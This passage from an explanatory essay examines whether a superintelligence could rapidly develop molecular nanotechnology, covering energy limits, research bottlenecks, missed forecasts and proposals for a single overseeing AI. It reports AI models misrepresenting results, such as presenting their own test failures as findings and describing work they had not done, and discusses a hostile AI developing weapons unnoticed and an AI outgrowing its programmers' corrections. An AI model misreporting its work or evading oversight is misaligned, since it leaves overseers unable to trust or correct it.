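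The figure for the brain is its 20 watts divided by Yudkowsky's count of 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the three kinds of operation are not really equivalent. By these figures, rod logic is about 10,000 times as efficient as the chip but only about twice as efficient as the brain. The kilogram computer's advantage over a brain comes almost entirely from using 5,000 times as much power.

An instruction may erase many bits, so rod logic doesn't necessarily use 35,000 times as much energy as it has to. *Nanosystems* also claims that a single logic gate could switch with less than 10⁻²¹ joules, which is below the Landauer limit. This doesn't violate the limit, which applies only to erasing information, because a gate that keeps enough information to run backwards doesn't erase any.

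Heat limits how tightly the gates can be packed. *Nanosystems* gives a size of about 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres per gate, so a trillion processors with a million gates each would fill a hundredth of a cubic centimetre. The rest of the kilogram could hold memory, power supplies and cooling. A kilogram packed solid with working gates would give off nearly 3 gigawatts of heat, as much as the output of a large power station, and would destroy itself at once. The book's most ambitious cooling system removes 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre, which would allow about 1 percent of those gates to run.

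Larger computers make the problem worse, because the heat they produce grows with their volume, which increases faster than the surface area that sheds it. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* considers nanodevices that use a billion watts per cubic metre. A ball of them two millimetres across would reach almost 1,300 °C if it cooled by radiation alone.

On the scale of a planet, energy runs out long before matter does. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would power about 1.8 billion tonnes of rod-logic computers, the mass of a diamond cube 800 metres on a side. On the one-hour schedule, replicators would pass that mass on the fourth day. If they turned more of the Earth into identical computers, there would be no power to run them. Even the Sun's entire output could power only about a twentieth of the Moon's mass in such computers.

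Extra matter is useful if the computers run more slowly. Friction between sliding rods falls as they slow down, so a large machine with slow rods can do more work per joule than a small one with fast rods, until erasing bits accounts for most of the energy used. A superintelligence that was short of energy and in no hurry would therefore have a reason to convert far more than a small mountain. One that wanted to think as fast as possible would keep its computer compact, because light takes almost three microseconds to cross even the 800-metre cube, and each processor could execute more than 2,000 instructions in that time.

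## Could superior intelligence shorten the years of laboratory work?

A superintelligence that wanted to turn matter into computers would first have to invent the machines that do it. Estimates of how long this would take differ enormously. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, it takes about a week. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), thinks a vast population of superhuman AIs could well have molecular nanotechnology after a year or two. A computational physicist who investigated the question in 2023 guessed that it would take at least 60 years at the pace of human research at the time, if it happens at all.

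Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how long a particular technology would take to develop with AI of a given ability. A crude estimate is easy to make and helps show where people disagree.

### How much does faster thinking help?

Suppose a fraction p of a project's time goes on thinking. The rest goes on waiting for the physical world, while people order parts, prepare samples and run instruments. If thinking becomes s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

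1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives an everyday example on a page called "Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?" A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, making it only two and a half times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
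|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 |

If thinking made up 80 percent of the physicist's 60 years, a mind 10,000 times faster than a human would finish those 48 years of thinking in less than two days, but it would still have 12 years of laboratory work to do. The 80 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share.

The real dispute is over those 12 years. If a superintelligence could also cut the laboratory work by a factor r, the formula becomes:

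1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s)

| Reduction in laboratory work (r) | Time for the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 5 |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 50 |
| 100 times | 6.5 weeks | 480 |
| 840 times | 1 week | 3,100 |

A superintelligence would therefore have to fit 12 years of laboratory work into about five days to meet a one-week schedule. Thinking even faster would barely help, because the thinking already takes less than two days.

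### Fewer, faster and better experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a fast mind would sometimes have to wait for results, but they argue that it would look for ways to avoid or shorten the wait. Their supplement lists several. The mind could find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with a faster one, or run many unreliable tests at once and combine the results. It could also change the equipment. Instead of asking a laboratory to make many drugs one after another, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them, or one that responds to radio signals, so that nobody has to carry out each instruction by hand.

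Choosing tests well can save a lot of time. If there are 1,000 possible explanations for a failed reaction, checking them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If each test can rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten tests are enough. A fiftyfold saving throughout the project would cut the 12 years to about three months. But this method works only if the right explanation is on the list and someone can devise tests that divide the list in half each time.

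Running tests in parallel also saves time, but only when they don't depend on each other. A thousand one-week experiments would take about 19 years one after another, or one week all at once with a thousand sets of equipment. If the experimenter has to see the results of each batch of 50 before designing the next, the thousand experiments take 20 weeks. Bootstrapping requires this kind of waiting at every generation, because nobody can test a second-generation machine until a first-generation machine has built it.

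The supplement also suggests skipping some tests. A designer could take the ten best guesses about an unknown fact and build a device that works whichever guess is right. This is sensible for one or two unknowns, but six unknowns with ten guesses each give a million combinations, and a device that works for all of them may be much harder to design than the original.

Two of the supplement's historical examples are weaker evidence for rapid progress than they first appear. Better methods and equipment let researchers on the Human Genome Project map most of the genome in the last two years, and the project finished $300 million under budget, but it still took 13 years instead of the planned 15. Later sequencing is better evidence for speed, since a modern machine can read a human genome in about a day, but researchers built several generations of new instruments over decades to reach that speed.

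The other example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. The supplement says physicists waited eight years to test the theory on new data, from the 1919 eclipse, but that careful thinkers didn't need to wait because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The wait was actually closer to four years, since Einstein completed the theory in 1915. The example shows that a good mind can learn a lot from old data. But astronomers had spent generations measuring Mercury's orbit, and one simple law governs gravity everywhere. Far less data exists on what a reactive molecule does on a particular diamond surface.

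### The physicist's case for delay

The 2023 investigation examined attempts to build with diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration, the network that Freitas and Merkle founded, produced about a dozen journal articles, all theoretical or computational. One early calculation tested a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In simulations, the germanium version pulled the pair off again four times out of five, and the silicon version did so every time. The calculation also found that two tools would fuse if their working ends touched. A later paper with more advanced simulations found that the germanium tool worked every time.

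The collaboration's only experimental team, Philip Moriarty's at Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group in the world had ever imaged the atoms of the diamond surface, and without an image the researchers couldn't tell whether they had placed anything. The careful calculations about diamond tools had no practical use until someone improved the microscopy, an obstacle that theorists easily miss.

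The physicist expected AI to help with some of this work, but not to remove the waiting. A program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but a chemist has to order materials, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong with the last attempt, such as contamination by a colleague. The physicist concluded that building nanomachinery would be a poor plan for a hostile AI, and that people would have a very good chance of detecting the attempt if they looked for it.

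Several readers replied that this missed the point, because the analysis covered roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion, whereas the scenarios are about what happens after one. The physicist answered that the aim was to examine one proposed method, not to refute all concern about AI. Another reader pointed out that an AI that can wait could easily accept an accurate simulation that takes weeks, and might tolerate even months if nobody noticed. This is a fair reply, but an AI that waits that long can't meet the one-week schedule.

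Later mechanosynthesis experiments have gone better than the physicist expected. According to the investigation, research on building with diamond-like material was "fairly dead", but CBN's researchers have since placed carbon pairs with a 93 percent success rate. However, they were building on silicon, and the physicist had suggested that the original collaboration might have got something useful if it had studied silicon as well.

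### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

In principle, a superintelligence could calculate what every tool would do, because physicists know the equations that govern electrons in molecules. But solving them exactly takes exponentially more work as the number of electrons grows, so chemists use approximations. The work for the most popular one, density functional theory, typically grows with the cube of the system's size, so doubling the size makes the calculation take 8 times as long. For one of the most trusted accurate methods, the work grows with the seventh power, so the same doubling makes it take 128 times as long.

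Faster computers help little with the accurate method. With 10,000 times as much computing power, a chemist could use density functional theory on systems about 22 times larger, but could use the accurate method only on systems less than 4 times larger. One reader of the physicist's investigation also noted that a superintelligence might be unable to invent nanotechnology without the computers that nanotechnology would provide.

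The founder of a company working on molecular nanotechnology made the strongest version of this case in an online debate. The founder had found that calculation methods fast enough to be practical gave precise predictions that often failed in the laboratory, so inventing nanotechnology would take years of experiments, "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine". The founder overstated the limits of the accurate method, claiming it couldn't handle anything bigger than helium, when chemists routinely use it on molecules with dozens of atoms. But a tool and its build site have more atoms than that, and small errors matter, as CBN found when it couldn't determine by calculation which of two bonds would break.

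The founder's opponent compared this to protein folding, which had also looked hopeless to calculate before AlphaFold provided a shortcut. The founder replied that AlphaFold learned from a large collection of measured structures, now in the hundreds of thousands, and that no such collection exists for mechanosynthesis. CBN's main series of carbon placements, by comparison, had 351 attempts. An AI trained only on approximate calculations would also learn their errors, and only experiments could show how large those errors were.

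The founder is right about the data that exists now, but an AI could reduce how much it needs. It could run accurate calculations on small fragments and use them to train a fast model for larger systems. Researchers already build such models, and the founder mentioned one that was trained on crystals and then did well on liquids and gases. An AI could also choose designs that are easy to predict. The founder agreed that this would work for finished machines, because an engineer can make the parts large, rigid and slow enough to be described by simulations that take little computation. It works less well for the reactions that build the parts, where bonds have to break and form.

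Someone in the debate guessed a 40 percent chance that 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, could invent molecular nanotechnology with almost no experiments and a computing budget equal to about 30,000 years on the largest supercomputer of the time. The founder said they absolutely could not, and compared the task to having a billion years to guess how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. That comparison is unfair, because no theory predicts the number of fingers, whereas chemistry follows known equations. But the computing budget still limits how accurately anyone could solve those equations. Neither answer rests on a calculation, and they differ so widely because little is known about the question.

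### Where AI has already sped up research

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and software, where checking an answer takes little time and no laboratory. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a programmer can run a test within seconds. *Import AI 466* (Clark, July 2026) describes a set of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed one of them in 14 hours for $251. The two organisations estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the model was between 6 and 49 times faster than a person, far short of 10,000 times.

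METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about a whole research programme. After 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

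The same assessment illustrates how individual speed differs from overall speed. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that were true and overall progress only doubled, the bottleneck formula would imply that AI had sped up just 55 percent of the work. This percentage is rough because METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence, but the formula would predict a gap like the one between 12 and 2.

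Overall progress still doubled, and METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this. This is encouraging for the thinking involved in nanotechnology, but much less so for the time spent waiting on experiments, because AI researchers run theirs on computers and don't have to cool a vacuum chamber with liquid helium or grow a new crystal before each one.

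### Can AI run a research project?

A fast researcher also has to decide which experiment to do and notice when it has gone wrong. Epoch AI tested AI models for these skills on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65 percent of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

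Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but none of the six models reached the employee standard. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. An AI with these habits in a chemistry laboratory could mistake a badly prepared sample for a discovery and waste weeks of instrument time following it up.

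Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a test that came closer to chemistry. They gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from scientists at US national laboratories, including some in computational chemistry and materials science. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 papers they produced met all the conditions, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the AI hadn't done. One of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, also judged all the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time. Extra time didn't help much. GPT-6 Astra, which did best, typically took 1.3 hours, while one of the weaker systems averaged 19.5.

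These are faults of today's models, and a superintelligence would by definition have far better judgement. The faults matter in the period before superintelligence, when AI may speed up some parts of nanotechnology research long before it can run the whole programme.

### Laboratories that AI can operate

People limit how fast experiments can be done, so some laboratories use robots for the physical work. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, software chooses recipes for new materials, and robots mix the powders, heat them and examine the results with X-rays. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists reanalyzed the X-ray data and argued that it hadn't made any new materials. The robots worked quickly, but the software did not reliably identify what they had made.

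In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more useful result. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and an automated laboratory tested them in six rounds. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40 percent. The first step of Drexler's route needs cheap, fast protein production. Each round tested thousands of mixtures in parallel, but GPT-5 still had to wait for a round to finish before it could learn from the results.

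Pipetting liquids into plates is much easier to automate than working with one reactive molecule at a time. No robot laboratory can yet make CBN's tool molecules, prepare its silicon and run its microscope without people. But general-purpose models are getting better at physical work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it never trained for. Its demonstrations include solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. Anthropic notes that speeding up laboratory research depends on AI's ability to act in the physical world.

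### Why some people expect gradual development

Paul Christiano expects AI to change research gradually at first, because AIs that are somewhat worse at research will come before one that is extremely good at it. He thinks AI systems will improve themselves mostly by doing research as people do, so he sees no threshold at which self-improvement suddenly begins. But he thinks this gradual change could still be fast, with AI going from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

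The bottleneck formula gives him some support. If 80 percent of a project is thinking, doubling the speed of thought makes the project 1.7 times faster. A tenfold increase makes it 3.6 times faster and a hundredfold increase 4.8 times, while the maximum is 5. AIs well short of superintelligence would therefore bring most of the gain. A superintelligence could still be far faster than them, but only by being much better at reducing the laboratory work.

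The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, argues that most progress has come from many small improvements, which spread from one firm to another, so a single project rarely gets far ahead of the rest of the world. He is also skeptical of visions of small, self-sufficient systems. Modern economies are productive because specialists trade with each other, and a nanofactory that built all its own parts would give up that advantage.

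Hanson's argument is strongest for the early stages. A superintelligence could copy itself to supply its own specialists in every field, but it would still have to buy microscopes, chemicals and electricity from the rest of the economy. Once it had a working nanofactory, it would depend much less on trade. Bacteria make nearly all their own parts from simple ingredients, so self-sufficiency at a small scale is at least possible.

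### What happened to the earlier forecasts?

Many of the dates forecast for nanotechnology have now passed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He said that in 1995 Drexler had been giving a rough date of 2015. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology later called molecular manufacturing plausible between 2015 and 2020 and almost certain by 2025. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to finish its first three stages by 2023: working mechanosynthesis with diamond, programmed assembly of complex structures, and massively parallel assembly.

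| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as of 1995 | Molecular nanotechnology around 2015 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Missed |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Molecular manufacturing almost certain by 2025 | Missed |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | Parallel assembly by 2023, commercial nanofactories by 2030 | First date missed, second still open |
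| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029 | Still open |

All the predicted dates that have passed were too early, Yudkowsky's by at least 16 years. The nearest to a success is the Nanofactory Collaboration's first stage, which some of its members have partly reached at CBN, a few years late and on silicon instead of diamond.

Forecasts about AI, by contrast, have often underestimated progress. Many people doubted Yudkowsky's claim that AI could solve protein folding. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. The clearest contrast is between two forecasts Kurzweil made in 2005, both by extrapolating from past progress. His date for human-level AI, which many experts once thought absurdly early, now looks reasonable, while his date for nanotechnology has passed with researchers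 placing only a few dozen carbon atoms at a time.

The missed dates are weaker evidence about a superintelligence than they might seem. They were forecasts about human researchers, and the Nanofactory Collaboration had far less money than it wanted and only one experimental team. A well-funded programme might have gone much faster even without AI. But the forecasters also failed to foresee some practical obstacles, such as how hard it would be to see the atoms on a diamond surface. A superintelligence might foresee more of them. It would need a laboratory to deal with the rest, and the length of the project would depend on how many obstacles remained and how long each took to fix.

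## What dangers and objections do nanotechnology-based futures raise?

If people or a superintelligence overcame the remaining obstacles and nanofactories worked roughly as Drexler described, almost every kind of product, including weapons, would become easy to make. Whoever controlled the machines could watch and alter nearly anything. Some writers on the Singularity found this so dangerous that they wanted to build AI quickly, before anyone had nanotechnology.

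### Should AI come before nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He estimated that if progress continued at its current pace and no other breakthrough interfered, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. Because this put nanotechnology ten years ahead of AI, he set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferably 2005. He thought extra money and effort could speed up AI fairly easily, but uploading was too far behind to catch up.

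He expected powerful organisations to develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could, keep it from everyone else, and use it for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons have several built-in limits that make war less likely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He admitted he found it hard to picture how the collapse would unfold or how governments would react. In a mailing-list message that year, he still gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving.

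By 2001 he had a fuller argument for developing friendly AI before nanotechnology. A friendly AI could help people deal with every later danger, including by working on defences against nanotechnology while refusing to design weapons. Nanotechnology would offer no comparable help with AI and would probably make it more dangerous, because nanocomputers would supply enormous computing power. With enough of it, people could build an AI by brute force without understanding how it worked, but the extra power wouldn't make it any easier to give the AI good goals.

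The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), made the argument more cautiously. He accepted that superintelligence has dangers of its own, but thought people would have to face them sooner or later. His main point was that dangerous self-copying machines might appear well before adequate defences, and that a superintelligence would shorten this gap by speeding up all nanotechnology research. Getting nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to reduce the risks from superintelligence.

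Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, object that Bostrom's argument assumes nanotechnology would do more harm than good without an AI to guide it. But the argument also works if nanotechnology is beneficial on balance, provided it carries a serious risk that a good AI could reduce. If the benefits are large, though, delaying them is a loss that the argument leaves out.

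A more damaging objection is that this reasoning encourages a race to build AI. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan called for an AI industry growing as fast as the early Web. He wanted supporters to oppose AI regulation and to evade it if it passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He also wrote that people were in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got. A later parody applied the same logic to fundraising. In the parody, 10⁵² future lives are at stake, so even a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives, and donors should hand over $3 quadrillion.

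The case for rushing to build AI depends on how soon nanotechnology is likely to arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful AI project has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, but takes so long that nanotechnology arrives first, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. A rushed AI that arrives first and removes the danger from nanotechnology is safer if its own risk is below 28 percent. If nanotechnology has only a 10 percent chance of arriving before the careful project finishes, its risk falls to 2 percent. The careful project then has a 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88 percent, chance of avoiding both disasters, and rushing is safer only if the rushed AI's risk is below about 12 percent.

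Nanotechnology did not arrive by 2010, so an AI project that hurried to beat it would have taken extra risks for no benefit. It is less clear whether the argument sped up AI, since companies had many commercial reasons to build it. Yudkowsky has since reversed his position. He and Soares argue in their 2025 book that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

### Joy's call to give up the research

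In Wired (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued for what he called relinquishment: people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. The worst weapons of the twentieth century had come from government laboratories, but companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit. The products might copy themselves, so knowledge alone could be enough to cause mass destruction. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers would quite likely come by about 2020.

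Joy rejected the defences he considered. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would protect the biosphere from dangerous replicators, much as an immune system protects a body. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a shield from developing the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere itself.

Joy modelled relinquishment on the abandonment of biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before an international treaty banned them in 1972. He recognised that nanotechnology would be harder to police because its commercial and military uses overlap. Inspectors would need access to company laboratories and computer networks, which would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrecy. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. The precedent is weaker than he suggested,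 because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

Yudkowsky replied in 2001 that there was no collective "we" to relinquish these technologies. If some countries stopped, others would continue, and the least responsible would develop them first. He suggested that advocates try relinquishment on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, likewise argued that broad bans would drive research underground, where terrorists might become the only experts.

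Kurzweil preferred to give up only a few specific capabilities. He endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server, so the copying would stop if the server stopped transmitting. As evidence that defences can keep up with threats, he pointed to computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at much less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks.

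These rules would prevent many accidents with little burden, so they are easier to defend than a ban on the whole field. But a hostile group would leave out the central server. The comparison with computer viruses is also weak, because people can restore a damaged computer from a backup. Kurzweil replied that lethal machines would provoke a far stronger response than viruses do. That is probably true, but the response might still come too late.

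### Two attempts to weigh the risks

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked into atomically precise manufacturing in the mid-2010s to decide whether to fund work on it. Its investigation was brief and relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and two of his critics, Jones and Moriarty.

Its main concern was weapons. Nanofactories could make existing weapons quickly and cheaply in a very small space. They could also speed up the design of new weapons by letting engineers build and test each version on the spot. This could upset the balance between major powers, start an arms race, or tempt one country to use force to stop another from getting the technology. It could also let a small group arm itself as heavily as only a state can now. Accidental grey goo was a much smaller concern. Drexler said someone would have to design it deliberately, and he and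 Chris Phoenix thought other dangers were more likely and more immediate.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk, and was highly uncertain whether faster progress would be good or bad. The people it consulted thought that anyone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching, unless a government developed them in secret. A superintelligence working in private could also escape notice.

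Umbrello and Baum tried to judge nanotechnology's overall effect on humanity by adding up its effects on six areas of life, plus a term for anything they had missed, but they didn't assign numbers.

| Area | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Verdict of Umbrello and Baum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Cheap goods and medicine | Unemployment, inequality | Modest benefit |
| Environment | Cheap solar power, removal of carbon dioxide from the air | More mining and deforestation | Very large benefit |
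| Military | Cheap precision weapons replace nuclear ones | Small groups gain powerful arsenals | Tentatively a benefit |
| Surveillance | Fewer crimes and terrorist attacks | Oppression | Unclear |
| AI | Easier monitoring of reckless developers | Faster computers leave less time to train AI safely | Harm, possibly large |
| Space travel | Lighter, cheaper spacecraft | None listed | Large benefit, but not urgent |

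They leaned towards a positive total, mostly because they considered climate change a better-established danger than the others, but said further study could easily reverse this. Without sizes for the terms, the total is close to a guess. Part of the biggest benefit has also shrunk since 2018, when they wrote that solar power could not yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. Ordinary solar panels are now among the cheapest sources of new electricity in many countries.

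Both assessments assume that humans develop the technology and decide how to use it. If a superintelligence invents it instead, the harm listed under AI mostly disappears, because nanocomputers would arrive too late to affect how people trained the AI. The harms in the other rows then depend on what the superintelligence wants.

### One system to oversee all matter

Joy's inspectors and Kurzweil's guidelines both require somebody to check what people do with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined a Sysop, a single operating system for the Solar System, that would check everything. It would watch even a quiet Earth full of people who had declined to upload, in case one of them used a home computer to create a mind and torment it.

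To prevent that, the Sysop would have to know what every computer was computing, including the computers running uploaded people's minds. An effective search for hidden victims might therefore amount to reading thoughts. Umbrello and Baum note that cheap sensors could also help citizens, who already use phone cameras to record police misconduct. But while citizens can judge a police officer's conduct on film, they would have little hope of judging the conduct of a mind far more intelligent than they are.

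Umbrello and Baum report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that an oppressive world government would be hard to remove because it would face no competition. Caplan thought nanotechnology was unlikely to produce such a government as long as enough other groups had the technology too, but the Sysop scenario removes that protection by design.

When Yudkowsky planned his own institute in 1999, he warned that gathering power for yourself doesn't make you safe, because someone else can take it and use it against you. He didn't trust voting either, since it gives power to whoever decides who the voters are. His solution was for the institute to publish its code and accounts, so that its staff could leave with both and start again elsewhere. Nobody could leave like this under a Sysop, because its authority would extend to all of human space.

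In 2001 he defended the difference by arguing that humans abuse power because evolution gave them the tendency, and that an AI wouldn't have it unless someone put it there. He added that if trusting any single entity is unsafe, a friendly AI would work this out and choose a world of many independent civilisations. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of corruption but a much weaker one to the fear of error, because an AI with a subtle mistake in its goals might use those same goals to decide whether it was safe to be in charge.

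He did propose ways to correct a young AI. One was a counter that would halt self-improvement after 50,000 changes that no programmer had reviewed, if the AI normally made about 1,000 a day. But he expected such safeguards to stop applying once the AI understood its programmers well enough to predict everything they would tell it. After that, people could still object, but their objections would have no effect unless the AI already agreed.

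Yudkowsky replies that having no overseer is worse, because one aggressor could then ruin everyone. If 100 independent civilisations each have a 1 percent chance of turning aggressive, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A single overseer with the same 1 percent chance of going wrong looks far safer.

That comparison assumes attackers beat defenders, but Yudkowsky conceded that either side could win. If defences hold, a bad civilisation can harm only its own inhabitants. On average, 1 person in 100 would then suffer, whereas under the overseer there would be a 1 percent chance that everyone suffered. The average harm is the same, but in the divided world most people would almost certainly be safe. The inhabitants of the bad civilisation would still have no hope of rescue, which was Yudkowsky's other reason for wanting a Sysop.

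A narrower overseer might avoid some of these problems. For instance, it could block only uncontrolled self-copying and attacks on other people, and need human consent every few years to keep running. It would miss some cruelty that a Sysop would catch, but people could still shut it down if they had made a mistake in its design.

### Religious hopes and technological destiny

Some critics object both to these futures and to the way people believe in them. Richard Jones has argued that the hopes of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, come from religion, and that its supporters assume technology will arrive whatever people choose. Writing in Wired, Joy similarly described the dream of robots that do all the work as a return to Eden, and the dream of uploading as a technological version of eternal life.

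These critics can cite much of the scenarios' language. In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky advised supporters to make people feel "the holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate". In 2001 he hoped the Singularity would bring "apotheosis", which literally means becoming a god, and he described endless life for everyone.

Kurzweil called nanotechnology the "inevitable result" of a long trend towards smaller devices. He expected the twenty-first century to bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the pace of 2000. Joy explained from his own experience why this attitude can be harmful. When he first read *Engines of Creation*, it made him feel calm. If nanotechnology was going to solve everything, he saw no need to work so hard on present problems.

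Some ethicists cited by Umbrello and Baum make the related complaint that studying the ethics of speculative nanotechnology takes attention away from products already on sale and makes doubtful predictions look respectable. Umbrello and Baum answer that a technology is easiest to steer before it has an industry behind it, even though people know least about it then.

Transhumanists can reply that a hope isn't false just because religions had it first. People prayed for cures long before medicine could provide them. Yudkowsky adds that nothing in physics or ethics requires humanity to stay as it is, and that he has never heard a good argument that pain and death are good. He also rejects the charge of fatalism. He wrote the 1999 plan as a guide to changing the future, which he expected to end in destruction without such efforts.

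His reply to the charge of fatalism is convincing for his own work, but less so for Kurzweil's, which relies on trends continuing. The critics who raise religion are right that people should be especially careful with predictions they badly want to come true. Kurzweil's date for nanotechnology, for example, passed without the technology arriving, though in 2000 he had more cautiously put self-copying nanomachines probably more than two decades away. Neither objection affects whether the machines would work.

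### What would stay scarce?

Supporters of nanotechnology often promise that it will make material goods almost free. According to Joy, Drexler expected assemblers to make any product for no more than the cost of wood. Michael Anissimov, then media director of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, went further. He wrote that solar-powered nanofactories supplied with natural gas could make houses, appliances and medical equipment thousands of times more cheaply than today.

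Energy alone makes that figure doubtful for the early machines. Building a one-tonne car at the 100 megajoules per kilogram that Drexler allowed for would take about 28,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents each, the electricity would cost $2,800, roughly a tenfold saving on a $30,000 car. A thousandfold saving would require electricity about 90 times cheaper or a far less wasteful process. Nanofactories that built their own solar panels might lower the price considerably, but waste heat would still limit production, if at a very high level. Freitas's ceiling of 10¹⁵ watts for the whole Earth would give each of eight billion people 125 kilowatts, enough to make about 100 kilograms of goods per day.

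Land would limit the savings on housing. If the plot accounts for half the price of a house, cutting the cost of construction to a thousandth only halves the total. Builders could add floors, dig down or build on the sea, but they couldn't put more than a few homes on the same stretch of beach. Moving into space would provide far more room and raw material, but without something like Yudkowsky's limit on copying, uploaded people could soon fill it, since 33 doublings would turn one person into more than eight billion.

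Owners could also keep some things scarce on purpose. Umbrello and Baum warn that licence fees and other restrictions could keep nanofactories in the hands of a few, while many others lose their jobs to the machines. They also doubt that more wealth would make people in rich countries much happier, citing a psychologist's estimate that material conditions account for at most about 10 percent of personal happiness. That is a fair caution for people who already have enough, but someone who lacks clean water or basic medicine would gain much more.

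Attention is harder to manufacture than physical goods. AI companions could listen to anyone for any length of time, and many people might be satisfied with that. But people who wanted attention from other humans would still compete for a limited number of waking hours. A singer could give every fan a perfect copy of a concert hall but would still have time to meet only a few of them.

Status can't become abundant, because it depends on comparison. However rich everyone becomes, only one in ten can be in the top tenth, and only one person can own the original of a famous painting. A nanofactory could make a copy that matched it atom for atom, but the artist wouldn't have touched the copy. Buyers who cared about that would bid against each other for the original, as they do now.
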